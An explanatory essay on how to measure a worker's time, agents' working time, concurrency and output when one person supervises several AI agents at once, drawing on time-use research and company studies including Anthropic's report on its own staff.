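# Measuring human output when one worker supervises many AI agents at once

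## What changes when one person runs several agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a delegated task over many steps, without a person directing each one. A coding agent, for example, reads a program's files, changes them, runs the tests and tries again when a test fails. During 2025 some software developers began running several agents at once, and in 2026 many more developers and a growing number of other office workers started doing the same. These workers now spend much of the day writing instructions, answering agents' questions and checking results, while the agents write most of the code or text.

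A worker's productivity is usually measured by dividing output by hours worked. When one person runs several agents, this ratio is as easy to calculate as before but much harder to interpret. Four tasks may have moved forward in the same hour, with an agent doing most of the typing and perhaps nobody reading the result closely.

Definitions of an agent vary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools for taking actions. That would include a chatbot that looks up a single web page. For measuring work, being able to delegate a task to the system matters more than whether it has tools, because delegation lets the person turn to something else.

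### Working with three or four agents at once

A session is one continuing thread of work between a person and an agent. Within a session, the agent works in runs, each lasting until it stops and needs the person. Anthropic timed such stretches, which it called turns, in its coding agent, Claude Code. It measured each turn from when Claude started until it finished, asked something or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 minutes the previous autumn.

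Each time an agent stops, it takes some of the person's time. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), or ask for missing credentials (12%). People most often interrupted Claude to correct it or to supply technical context it lacked.

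*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer running several sessions at once to handle three tickets, which are written requests for changes to a program. One is for a new feature in the part that users see, one is for a fix to a bug behind the scenes, and one is for more tests. The developer opens a session for each, specifies the work and leaves the agents to it. When the bug-fixing agent stops with a question, the developer answers while the other two carry on. Then the agent on the new feature finishes. The developer reviews its result, asks for a dark colour theme as well, and switches back to whatever needs attention next.

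Running several agents goes less smoothly in practice. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people in their own research organisation at Microsoft, all experienced at working this way and most used to running two to four sessions at once. They had usually started doing so to fill the time spent waiting for a single agent. All 14 found coordinating and monitoring the agents a burden. Some returned to a session to find that the agent had been waiting for an answer to a question. One forgot what they had told the agent in the first window by the time they returned to it. Another found that when two agents worked on overlapping code, reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks one after the other would have. Because the study recruited heavy users, it is good evidence of what the work is like but not of how many people do it.

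Developers had described much of this a year earlier. Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, was sceptical at first because somebody has to review the code that agents write. A single agent already produced code faster than he could comfortably review it, and more agents would only put him further behind. He still reviewed and merged only one significant change at a time, but he partly changed his mind after finding other tasks he could hand off without much extra mental effort. Some produced nothing he meant to keep, such as a trial of an unfamiliar library or an explanation of how an old part of the program worked. Others were small repairs, such as getting rid of a warning message. He also delegated real work when he had already specified it in detail, since checking code against one's own plan takes much less effort than working out what a stranger's code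 is for.

Around the same time, Gergely Orosz reported in *New trend*, an issue of the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, that he had heard of success with parallel agents only from senior engineers. He thought their old jobs might have prepared them, since a technical lead already follows two to five streams of other people's work, reviews the code from all of them, handles constant interruptions and delegates in writing. But Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, told Orosz that he ran parallel agents less than he used to because "it's only so much my mind can review". Orosz left open whether the practice made engineers more productive or only made them feel more productive.

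By September 2026, GitHub, the largest host of shared code, was teaching beginners to run several agents at once (Cinnamon, 2026, *GitHub Copilot app for Beginners*). The complaint about attention persisted, however. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) recalls days with one agent on a bug, one on a feature, one on the website and one on marketing. He copied customers' bug reports between threads by hand and tried to remember which agent was changing which part of the code. "The bottleneck wasn't the agents," he writes. "It was me." His remedy was to add an orchestrator, an agent that starts the other sessions, briefs them and acts as his main point of contact. Such arrangements make it harder to say how many agents a person is supervising.

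Most of the evidence comes from software. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, software engineering accounted for almost half, and no other field for more than a few percentage points. Other uses are growing, even within a coding tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the share devoted to writing and data analysis roughly doubled between October 2025 and April 2026, to about a fifth. Methods that work for developers may work poorly in other fields, because a program usually comes with pass-or-fail tests and a record of every change, and a contract or a sales plan has neither.

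### What output per hour takes for granted

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, defines it as the ratio of real output, meaning output with price changes taken out, to the hours that people worked to produce it:

labour productivity = real output ÷ hours worked

Hours worked include coffee breaks and time when a machine is down, but not holidays. That rule counts the time a developer spends waiting for an agent, but not the time the agent spends working. The definition still works when people use agents, but some assumptions that managers and researchers tend to make when they apply it to one person or one task no longer hold.

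One assumption is that each hour belongs to one task. Timesheets depend on this, because the hours charged to separate tasks have to add up to the hours in the day. In the example of the three tickets, all three advance during the same hour. Charging the full hour to each ticket triples the developer's recorded day, and charging it only to the ticket on the screen records no time for the other two. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a note from the research organisation METR, counts each period once, however many sessions the person was active in. This gives a sound total for the day but doesn't show how much of it each task took.

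Measures of individual output also assume that the worker produced what is counted. A technical note from the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that its productivity figures reflect the joint effect of many influences, including technology and capital investment, rather than labour's specific contribution to growth in output. For an individual, however, people commonly treat output as the person's own doing, and a count of finished tickets in a performance review makes sense only on that assumption. With agents the assumption fails, and the error is hard to correct because the person's share of the work is not a fixed fraction. Anthropic had a model sort the decisions in each session and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. When the user seemed to be an expert in the subject, each instruction led to about 12 actions and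 3,200 words of output, compared with about five actions and 600 words for novices, so some of what the agent does is evidently due to the person instructing it.

The assumption that matters most for safety is that whoever made a piece of work has read it. Someone who writes code by hand goes through every line at least once, but reading an agent's code is a separate step that a busy person can shorten or skip. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, describes a session that starts well with two agents, grows to four, and by noon has the developer accepting whatever comes in. He writes that this "feels like productivity." Reading everything is often unrealistic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, calculate that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all that their agents write. Willison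 (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, reports on at least one team that has deliberately given up code review. Its developers write specifications and test scenarios and leave the code unread. Two teams could therefore show the same output per hour even if one knows its product thoroughly and the other has never read the code.

### Supervisory control

A similar change took place decades ago in power plants and aircraft, where computers took over continuous control and people oversaw them. Engineers call this supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, defines it in the strict sense as work in which a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer itself acts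 on the process and responds to its sensors. The name comes from the supervision of staff, who turn general directives into detailed actions and report back in summary. In a repeating cycle, the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the experience to plan better. One supervisor can oversee many automatic systems this way, but cannot be aware of everything that happens in them.

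The workshop also noted that trust affects how supervisors spend their time. Operators who distrust a system spend much more time checking it, and past a certain point they prefer to do the job themselves. Developers supervising agents would do the same. But a plant operator can compare a temperature with its target value, whereas a developer who receives several hundred lines of new code has no such number and must judge whether the code is right.

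In the older research, Sheridan's *Automation*, a short statement on where the field should go, urged researchers to monitor what people actually do throughout the day rather than what they say they do. Hochstein's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) draws on cognitive systems engineering, a related field from the early 1980s. The field's main idea, in his account, is that new automation gives people a different kind of work, not simply less of it. He reads the study of Anthropic's staff as an example, with human attention as the scarce resource.

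### Four quantities, and who needs them

Four quantities describe this kind of work: human time, agent time, output and quality of oversight. Human time consists of attention time, which a person spends specifying, steering, checking or reviewing agents' work, and the time spent on everything else in the day. Each minute of attention time is counted once. Agent time is the total time all agents spend working, excluding time spent waiting for a person. It can be much greater than human time, and at Anthropic it is already several times employees' hours. Output is preferably measured as lasting output, meaning work that somebody accepted and nobody later reverted or redid. Quality of oversight is how reliably the supervisor finds serious flaws before accepting the work.

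Leaving out any of these figures can lead to mistakes, because a worker can improve some of them at the expense of the others. A developer who stops reviewing the agents' work will spend less time and probably deliver more, at least until someone finds the flaws.

Employers need the figures to decide whom to hire and how much to spend on agents. They are already making such decisions. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior positions make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring than before. Researchers who estimate AI's effect on work need the figures because an error in counting human time makes any estimate of the time saved wrong too. People responsible for safety are concerned specifically with whether supervisors have time to check what agents do, because many plans for keeping AI systems in check rely on human approval, which does little if the human is too busy to look.

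### An invented working day

The table below describes an invented working day of a software developer. A "change" is a set of edits the developer submits for the team to accept into the shared program, and reverting a change means removing it from the program.

| The invented day | Figure |
|---|---|
| Time at work | 8 hours |
| Meetings and other work | 2 hours |
| Attending to agents | 6 hours |
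| Sessions, all open throughout those 6 hours | 4 |
| Runs, over all sessions | 48 |
| Length of each run | 12 minutes |
| Attention that each run needs | 7.5 minutes |
| Changes submitted | 12 |
| Changes accepted | 9 |
| Accepted changes later reverted | 1 |
| Changes that last | 8 |
| Time the 8 lasting changes would have taken without agents | 20 hours |
| Part of those 20 hours that is work nobody would have done without agents | 8 hours |

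The runs are much longer than the 45-second median that Anthropic measured across all its users. A person who leaves one agent alone to attend to three others needs longer runs, and the median includes many people who watch a single agent. The last row covers work the team would never have found time for, such as a convenient internal tool or a cleanup. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic put such tasks at 27% of the work they did with Claude's help, so they make up a somewhat larger share of the invented developer's work.

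## Recording how the worker's time is spent

In the example, the invented developer gave the agents six hours of attention. A real office would have to measure that time, and timing each session from open to close, as people do when they charge hours to projects, would greatly overstate it. If four sessions stay open for six hours each, the total is 24 hours in an eight-hour working day. For three-quarters of those 24 hours, the developer is busy with another session while the agent in the timed one works or waits for an answer. Dividing the day's output by 24 hours instead of 6 would make the developer's attention look a quarter as productive as it was.

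### Three rules for a shared minute

Whoever keeps the record needs a rule for minutes when several sessions are open. One rule assigns the whole minute to the session the worker is attending to. Another splits the minute equally among all open sessions. The simplest counts the minute once for the worker and doesn't divide it among tasks.

In the invented day, every session needs the same amount of attention, so assigning minutes to the main task and splitting them equally both give each session an hour and a half. The two rules give different results when one task is harder than the others. The table shows a version of the day in which one session, on a difficult bug, takes three of the worker's six hours and the other three sessions take an hour each.

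| Rule | Hours for the difficult bug | Hours for each other session | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopwatch on each session | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Assign to the main task | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Split equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Count once for the person | not divided | not divided | 6 |

Assigning each minute to the worker's main task shows which kinds of work take up attention, which a manager would want to know before handing more of that work to agents. This method requires knowing which task had the worker's attention, and some minutes don't belong to any single task. For example, a developer who is deciding which of three agents to answer first, or reading an orchestrator's summary of all three, is attending to all of their work at once.

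Splitting time equally among open sessions suits those minutes and requires only a list of the sessions. It works poorly as a general rule because it assigns as much time to a forgotten session as to the one the developer is struggling with. Opening a fifth session also lowers the time recorded for each of the other four, even if they need as much attention as before.

Hours worked, and any productivity figure based on them, should use only the count for the person. METR follows this rule when it counts ten-minute windows in which a user sent a message. A sensible procedure is to establish the person's total first, assign minutes to a main task wherever there is one, and split only the remaining minutes between tasks. The task hours must then add up to the person's total. If they don't, someone has counted a minute twice.

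### Diaries, reconstructed days, prompts and logs

A time-use diary lists a person's activities over a day, with the time each began and ended. For the American Time Use Survey, interviewers telephone people and go through the previous day in order, recording one main activity at a time. The survey does not record what else people were doing at the same time, except for looking after children under 13 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2018). Robert Drago and Jay Stewart, writing for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, concede that this makes the record incomplete.

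European surveys capture more because they share a design that divides the day into 144 ten-minute slots and has codes for both main and secondary activities, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. For some activities, the secondary code makes a large difference. In the wearable-camera records used in *A validation study of the Eurostat harmonised European time use study (HETUS)*, eating was people's main activity for an average of 54 minutes a day, but the total was 115 minutes when eating while doing something else was included. For television, the figures were 64 and 101 minutes. Keeping an eye on an agent can also be a secondary activity, because people do it during meetings or while writing an email.

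Neither format would record the invented day well. The American one would show only that the developer was working. In the European one, every ten-minute slot would contain two sessions, because the developer moves on after seven and a half minutes, and other agents might be running in the background. Two codes can't record all of that. A team could adapt the European format by using the main code for what the person is doing and the secondary code for how many agents are working.

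In the day reconstruction method, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced in 2004, people write a diary of the previous day, dividing it into episodes and noting roughly when each began and ended. They then answer the same questions about every episode: what they were doing, where, with whom and how they felt. They can tick several activities for one episode, so the method records overlaps, but not how many minutes went to each activity. It would work for a morning made up of a meeting and one long review. But few people could reconstruct 48 short spells of attention a day later, and most would probably merge them into a single episode of running agents. A timestamped list of the messages they sent would help them recall the separate spells.

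Experience sampling does away with memory almost entirely. A phone or computer prompts people at random moments, and they report what they are doing right then. The share of prompts that catch an activity estimates the share of time it takes. Six of the invented developer's eight hours went to agents, so about three-quarters of the prompts should find the developer attending to one. The likely error depends on the number of prompts:

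standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the true share and n is the number of answers. Eight prompts a day for 20 working days give 160 answers and a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. The estimate would usually fall within about half an hour of the true six hours. The real margin is somewhat wider, because the formula is for independent answers and answers from the same day tend to be similar.

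Researchers can use a prompt to record both what the person is doing and which agents are working at that moment, so prompts handle overlap better than a diary does. However, they add to the interruptions that workers already complain about.

Computer logs take no effort from the worker and often go back months. They record exactly when the worker sent a message, when the agent stopped, and when somebody accepted a change, across all sessions at once. But if a developer has four sessions open, the log doesn't show which one they were reading. It also misses 20 minutes spent thinking about a design without typing, and a window left open over lunch looks like working time. For most teams, I expect logs to be the best source for when things happened, with prompts on a sample of days asking workers what they are doing.

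### How far to trust recalled hours

Most surveys of AI at work ask people how many hours they spent instead of using any of these instruments. In *The overestimated workweek revisited*, Robinson, Martin and colleagues (2011) compared such answers with time diaries from the United States and Belgium and concluded that employed people overestimate their working hours by 5–10%.

*Is the workweek really overestimated?* (Frazis and Stewart, 2014) corrects that conclusion. In one column of the main table of American results, the average for all workers was lower than both the men's average and the women's, which is impossible. When Frazis and Stewart redid the analysis, the amount of overstatement depended on how people were asked about their hours. People who gave their "usual" hours in the time-use survey overstated them by 3.7 hours a week. Those who reported the hours they had actually worked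 in the previous week, in a separate labour force survey, came within 0.2 hours of the diaries on average.

Frazis and Stewart also warn against a tempting reading of the data. The people who report the longest hours show the largest gap between their answers and their diaries, and it is easy to conclude that people who work long hours exaggerate more. But a reported figure is the true figure plus an error:

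reported hours = true hours + error

Ranking people by reported hours concentrates those who overreport their hours by a large amount at the top, even if the errors are unrelated to actual hours. Ranking developers by the hours they say they spend on agents will have the same effect.

Recall is much worse for tasks that overlap. Robinson and colleagues describe a study from around 2000 in which the same people estimated their time on nine household tasks and kept a diary. Men estimated 23 hours a week but recorded 10, and women estimated 32 but recorded 17. Adding tasks that people did alongside something else narrowed the gap by only two or three hours, and asking about yesterday instead of last week didn't narrow it at all. These figures don't come from the table that Frazis and Stewart criticised. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the gap arises partly because people like to appear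 industrious, and partly because household tasks overlap (a washing machine runs while its owner does something else), which makes them almost impossible to count separately.

Running agents is more like housework than a factory shift. A developer's answer to "How many hours did you work last week?" is therefore probably good enough to use, but their separate estimates of the time spent reviewing, prompting and fixing are likely to add up to too many hours.

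### Coding a supervisor's day

Chief executives also spend their days directing other people's work in many separate conversations. For *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, Bandiera, Prat and colleagues recorded how 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in six countries used their time. Interviewers phoned each executive, or more often a personal assistant, every day for a week. They asked what the executive had planned for that day and actually done, and at the end of the week they checked the assistant's account with the executive.

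For each activity, the interviewers recorded its type, how far ahead the executive had planned it, how many people took part, and which business functions they came from. The researchers then divided the 42,233 activities into 15-minute blocks, so that a three-hour meeting counts 12 times as much as a 15-minute call.

Much of this carries over to a person supervising agents. The record would list the number of agents at work instead of the number of participants, and the kind of task instead of the business function. Comparing plans with events is also useful, because it separates the reviews a developer intended to do from the interruptions that agents caused. But the time threshold would have to change. The interviewers recorded only activities longer than 15 minutes, which would exclude all 48 of the invented developer's spells of attention.

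The types of activity also have to change. Six codes are enough for most purposes:

| Code | What the person is doing | Attention time? |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Writing instructions and gathering what the agent will need | Yes |
| Steering | Answering an agent's questions, correcting its course, giving permissions | Yes |
| Reviewing | Reading and testing what an agent delivered, repairing it by hand, deciding whether to accept it | Yes |
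| Switching | Finding the session that needs attention and recalling where it stood | Yes |
| Waiting | Nothing else, until an agent finishes | No |
| Other work | Meetings, email, work without agents | No |

The code records what the worker is doing, regardless of what the agents are doing. A worker who follows an agent's progress closely, ready to step in, is steering, while one who has looked away and is passing the time is waiting. Repairing an agent's work by hand counts as reviewing, because the repairs would not exist without that work and leaving them out would make agents look better than they are. Switching between sessions counts as attention time for a similar reason, but it should have its own code because it is the part most likely to grow as people add sessions.

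One spell of attention from the invented day might consist of a minute of switching, five minutes of reviewing and a minute and a half of specifying the next step. Forty-eight such spells would need more than 140 diary entries, which is too many to keep up for long. The developer could instead classify the activities in one randomly chosen hour a day, using the log to see where each spell began, or choose one of the six codes whenever a prompt arrives. Having two people code the same recorded hour separately would test the definitions before anyone relies on the results. If the two often disagree about what is steering and what is reviewing, the definitions need revising.

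### From making to checking

In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) asked professional engineers who used AI assistants whether they felt they spent more or less time on six kinds of task. They surveyed 158 engineers in October 2024 and 101 in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. By the second survey, 82% felt they spent less time writing code.

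The engineers' answers show a shift towards checking only when tasks are grouped. Among those who took part twice, time spent on each individual task did not change by a statistically significant amount over the six months, but the balance moved from designing, writing and restructuring code towards reviewing, testing and debugging. On a five-point scale, the average gap in favour of the checking tasks widened from 0.26 to 0.53. The scale runs from "much less" to "much more" time, so it shows whether time rose or fell, but not by how many minutes.

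Survey answers about code review stayed close to "about the same", which surprised Vella and Blincoe. They suggest that engineers may not think of deciding whether to keep an AI's suggestion as code review, so a survey that lists only traditional tasks has no place for it. They propose a new category, supervisory engineering work, which consists of directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. The codes for specifying, steering and reviewing cover much the same work.

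The study is based on perceptions, so evidence from logs usefully complements it. Vella and Blincoe cite an analysis by Xu and colleagues of open-source projects before and after the arrival of GitHub's assistant, Copilot. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code afterward but produced 19% less original code themselves. Both studies mostly concern assistants that people used one request at a time. Vella and Blincoe also surveyed only current users, so their results leave out engineers who had tried the tools and stopped using them.

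*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) puts "botsitting", a word it coined for the labour of making AI usable, at 6.4 hours a week. Of that, 2.3 hours went on giving the AI context, 2.2 on supervising its output, 1.7 on debugging and the remaining 0.2 on such things as cleaning up and moving between tools. The figures come from a survey of 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer (3,000 in the United States and 1,500 each in Britain and Australia), carried out between December 2025 and January 2026. Glean, which sells an AI platform for workplaces, sponsored the research.

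I would not put much weight on the exact figure. Botsitting makes up 37% of the time that respondents spend with AI, which implies about 17 hours a week with AI in total. Respondents arrived at these numbers by recalling several overlapping activities, and the housework studies found the largest errors in that kind of recall. The definition of botsitting is also debatable. It includes adding knowledge that the AI couldn't have had and excludes generating a draft, yet a good instruction may be the most valuable thing a worker contributes all day. Glean also has a commercial interest in the survey's finding that people lose time to tools that don't share context.

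Hinds and colleagues suggest that botsitting takes up much of the 11 hours a week that workers say automation saves them. That follows only if workers left botsitting out of their estimates, and many may have already subtracted it.

Respondents to the Glean survey said that 36% of their sessions with AI failed and needed a restart or substantial rework. A survey by the research organisation Epoch AI, *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, found less rework. Workers kept about two-thirds of AI outputs with at most minor edits, and made major changes to or mostly redid only 5%. Both results can be true because people may abandon a failed session before it produces anything they would call an output. Epoch AI also found no consistent relationship between how much people edit and how much time they say they save, so a count of edits is a poor substitute for a record of time.

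Surveys that ask about hours at work can miss another change. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees. Ye was regularly on site over eight months, sat in on meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. The fieldwork ran from April to December 2025, according to heise online's *Study: AI does not make work easier, but more intense*.

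In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye described people sending prompts during lunch, just before meetings and in the evening when an idea came to them. They took on tasks that a colleague would once have done. Many kept several threads of work going at once, and some ran several agents. While working they spoke of momentum, but looking back, some said they felt busier and less able to switch off.

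The research covered one company, had no comparison group, did not count the minutes, and was still in progress when Ye and Ranganathan described it. Ranganathan also co-authored the Glean survey, so the two sources are not fully independent. The finding still matters for record-keeping, because a record that covers only office hours will miss evening prompts and overstate output per hour. If the invented developer recorded eight hours but worked another half hour in the evening, output per hour would look about 6% higher than it was. Prompts sent at lunch are harder to account for, because two minutes of typing add almost nothing to the total but may spoil a half-hour break. The record should therefore include the time of day as well as the duration.

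### Privacy and the effect of being recorded

A record detailed enough to separate reviewing from switching also shows when a worker took lunch, how fast they read and what they typed to agents after hours. Those messages may contain customers' data or candid remarks about colleagues. Measuring time rarely requires the text of messages, so it is safest to keep only the times and activity codes. Workers can also code their own days and hand over only the totals. In the EU, data protection law forbids employers from collecting more personal data than their purpose requires.

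Promising to keep the record out of performance reviews helps with accuracy as well as fairness. Hinds and colleagues found that 38% of workers use AI tools their employer hasn't approved. Among those who report gains in both productivity and quality, 36% hide how much AI helps them. Logs of the approved tools already miss some of this work, and they will miss more if people fear a manager will hold the record against them.

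Even honest participants may behave differently while someone is recording them. A developer who knows their reviews are being observed will probably read more carefully than usual. The study will then overstate how long reviewing normally takes, and anyone who uses it to judge oversight will think the oversight is more thorough than it is.

A team that has logs can test whether keeping a diary changes how people review agents' work. Half the team keeps a diary for the first fortnight and the other half for the second, while the logs run for everyone throughout. If the people keeping diaries take longer than their colleagues to accept an agent's finished work, the diary is probably changing how they review, and the difference gives a rough idea of how much.

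The people who agree to take part may also be unusual. Only 17% of the eligible firms joined the study by Bandiera and colleagues, although the researchers promised each chief executive a personal analysis of how they used their time. The seven-day Belgian diaries had response rates of 27% and 37%. Workers who already have too many agent sessions open are the most likely to refuse, and their days are the most important to record.

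## Counting agent time and concurrency

Agents' hours are easier to record than a person's, because the software logs when each run starts and stops. It is less obvious which hours to add up, and the companies that publish such figures count different ones.

The lengths of runs and sessions give both agent time and waiting time:

agent time = sum of the lengths of all runs

waiting time = total time that sessions are open − agent time

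In the invented day, 48 runs of 12 minutes come to 576 minutes, or 9.6 hours of agent time. The four sessions were open for 24 hours in total, so the agents waited for 14.4 hours, or 60% of the time. Each wait lasted 18 minutes on average.

Dividing agent time by the developer's eight hours at work gives 1.2 agent hours per human hour. Counting the hours that sessions were open instead would give 24 ÷ 8, or 3.0, for the same day.

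Concurrency is the number of agents working at the same moment. Its average depends on the period chosen:

average concurrency = agent time ÷ length of the period

peak concurrency = the largest number of agents working at any one moment

Over the six hours the developer spent on agents, average concurrency was 9.6 ÷ 6, or 1.6. The next table shows how long each number of agents worked at once during the invented day.

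| Agents working at once | Hours of the day | Agent hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 6.0 | 9.6 |

For 4.8 hours at least one agent was working, and during those hours an average of 2.0 were working at once. The peak was 4, for only 12 minutes. All four can work at once even if the developer is always attending to one of their sessions, because the developer sometimes attends to an agent that is already working, for example by watching the start of a run to check that the agent is doing what was asked.

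This developer could therefore reasonably claim to be running 1.2, 1.6, 2, 3 or 4 agents. The average over all six hours is the best single figure. Leaving out the time when no agent was working inflates the average for a developer who lets every session stall, because the stalled time isn't counted. The peak shows how much could have gone wrong at once, but it reveals little about a typical hour.

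### What counts as work

An agent spends much of a run waiting for its tools, such as a test suite that takes 20 minutes. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed every second of a 14.6-hour overnight run in which agents built 11 features of an iPhone app one after another. The model was working for only 26% of that time, or about 3.8 hours. Counting the whole run would therefore give almost four times as many agent hours as counting only the model's work.

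Blahunka's rules for dividing the time are a good starting point for anyone with similar logs. A tool call lasts from when the agent issues it until the result comes back. If two calls overlap, the overlapping time counts toward the more expensive one. Time within a turn when no tool call is running counts as model time, and time between the end of a turn and the next message counts as idle. Blahunka had another agent apply these rules to the transcripts, and it estimated that about 10% of the time would end up in the wrong category.

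Agent time should include the time that tools take, because the agent is still working on the task and the person is free to do something else. It should exclude time spent waiting for a person, but in Blahunka's setup idle agents were often waiting for another agent, a managing session that approved each plan, started two AI reviewers and merged the finished feature. Time spent waiting for such a manager needs its own category, because counting it as waiting for a person would wrongly attribute the delay to the person.

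Subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task, also need to be counted carefully. Suppose one agent starts three subagents and does nothing for the ten minutes they take. That makes 30 minutes of agent time and a concurrency of three, but the person is still supervising a single session. A record should give concurrency both with and without subagents. The first figure describes how much work the machines are doing, and the second is closer to what the person has to keep in mind.

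### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The most detailed company figures come from the study Anthropic published on 16 October 2026. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of it, says the study used employment records, AI usage logs, measures of output for several jobs, a staff survey, Slack communication patterns, calendars, and job interview scorecards. The researchers also interviewed 17 employees to help interpret the numbers.

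Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, interactive agents, meaning those in sessions that an employee runs directly, worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. PyTorchKR puts the figure at 19 for the research organisation alone. The count leaves out agents that run without an employee directing them, so the total for the company is higher. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, adds that the two kinds of agent together first worked more hours than humans in March.

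The ratio of agent hours to human working hours is easy to misread as the number of agents running at once. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) describes Anthropic's employees as "surrounded by six agents every day", but the ratio includes hours that agents work at night and on weekends. Six agent hours for each hour of a 40-hour week is 240 hours a week, or an average of 1.4 agents working around the clock. The total also includes subagents, and the study assumes the 40 hours instead of measuring them. If employees worked 50 hours a week, the ratio would be 4.8.

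The treatment of waiting time matters more. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the study counts the running time of interactive sessions and excludes any wait longer than 30 minutes. Read literally, that leaves shorter waits in the total. The invented developer's agents wait 18 minutes on average, so most of their waiting would count as work, and the day's ratio would be close to 3.0 instead of 1.2.

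The possible error is large because Anthropic's agents wait so much. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. If the six hours included waiting in that proportion, only 1.2 hours would be work. The six hours may well include less waiting, because the 80% might cover long waits that they exclude. Until a company separates work from waiting, it is safest to treat a ratio like this as an upper limit on agent time.

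**Reading load.** The study also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write. It converted the output of interactive sessions from tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, into words, and assumed a normal reading speed:

reading time in minutes = output tokens × 0.75 words per token ÷ 250 words per minute

Hochstein gives the results by department for one week of agents' output.

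| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has only 168 hours, as Hochstein points out, so even an engineer who never slept would fall behind. The 424 hours of reading correspond to about 6.4 million words. Someone who read for six hours every working day would get through 450,000 words a week, or 7% of the total.

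The share of the engineers' code that goes unread could be lower than 93%, because output tokens cover everything a model writes in a session, including tool commands and drafts it later replaces, and a reviewer needs to see only the final version. It could also be higher, because few people can check code at 250 words a minute. Either way, engineers have to choose what to read.

Employees have responded by spending more effort on managing agents, which the study calls meta-work. The researchers used an automatic classifier to sort a sample of 2,000 chats with Claude, based on one-line summaries, into those about the work itself and those about organising agents' work. Meta-work included writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning or reviewing other agents' tasks, building dashboards to monitor them, and documenting ways of working. Its share rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in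 spring 2026. Hochstein notes that it was highest in the infrastructure department, at 29%.

Staff did some things any manager would recognize, such as writing specifications for teams of agents, having one agent review another's output and giving agents performance reviews. Zhou reports that the number of guides employees had written for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500. In an April survey that Token Runner quotes, 20% of the answers to an open question about daily work described a shift "from actually doing work to managing Claudes".

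The 22% is a share of chats, not of time, so a two-minute request for a dashboard counts as much as a session that lasts all afternoon. It also excludes ordinary supervision within a chat about the work itself, such as correcting an agent halfway through a bug fix. Attention time, in the sense used for the invented day, must therefore be much larger. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, although Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the rise to the company's growth.

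More hours of agent work would matter little if employees produced no more as a result. Commits (saved sets of code changes) per engineer had risen to 5.1 times their December 2025 level, but the company had also tripled in size within a year and its revenue had surged, so the rise could have had other causes. To isolate the effect of agents, the researchers followed 192 engineers who adopted them and 74 who had not. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions.

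The comparison used two-way fixed effects, a standard method that can be written as:

code produced = the engineer's usual level + the month's effect on everyone + the effect of adopting agents + error

The first term removes lasting differences between engineers, such as one engineer always writing more code than the others. The second removes anything that affected all engineers in a given month, such as a product launch. After these adjustments, adopters' output rose by a large and statistically significant amount compared with that of engineers who had not adopted agents at the time.

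The researchers then checked code quality by comparing agents' code with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and directory. They measured how much of it people deleted within 90 days, how much they removed in bug fixes, and how much they explicitly reverted. They also counted signs of haste, such as notes to fix something later and comments that switch off automatic warnings. According to 华尔街见闻, agents' code and handwritten code did not differ significantly in how often people deleted or reverted it.

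This is better evidence than a chart of rising commits, but the researchers acknowledge that "tool adoption is not random". An engineer who is about to start a project with a lot of new code has a good reason to try agents that month, and would have written more code anyway. The method cannot remove this bias, because it is specific to one engineer in one month. The quality check has a similar weakness, since engineers choose which code to write by hand and may keep the hardest parts for themselves. Code that nobody rereads also tends to survive for 90 days, whatever its quality.

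The researchers add that "More code does not necessarily mean better code or business impact." Anthropic sells the agents it studied, and PyTorchKR notes that the company published only aggregated figures, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

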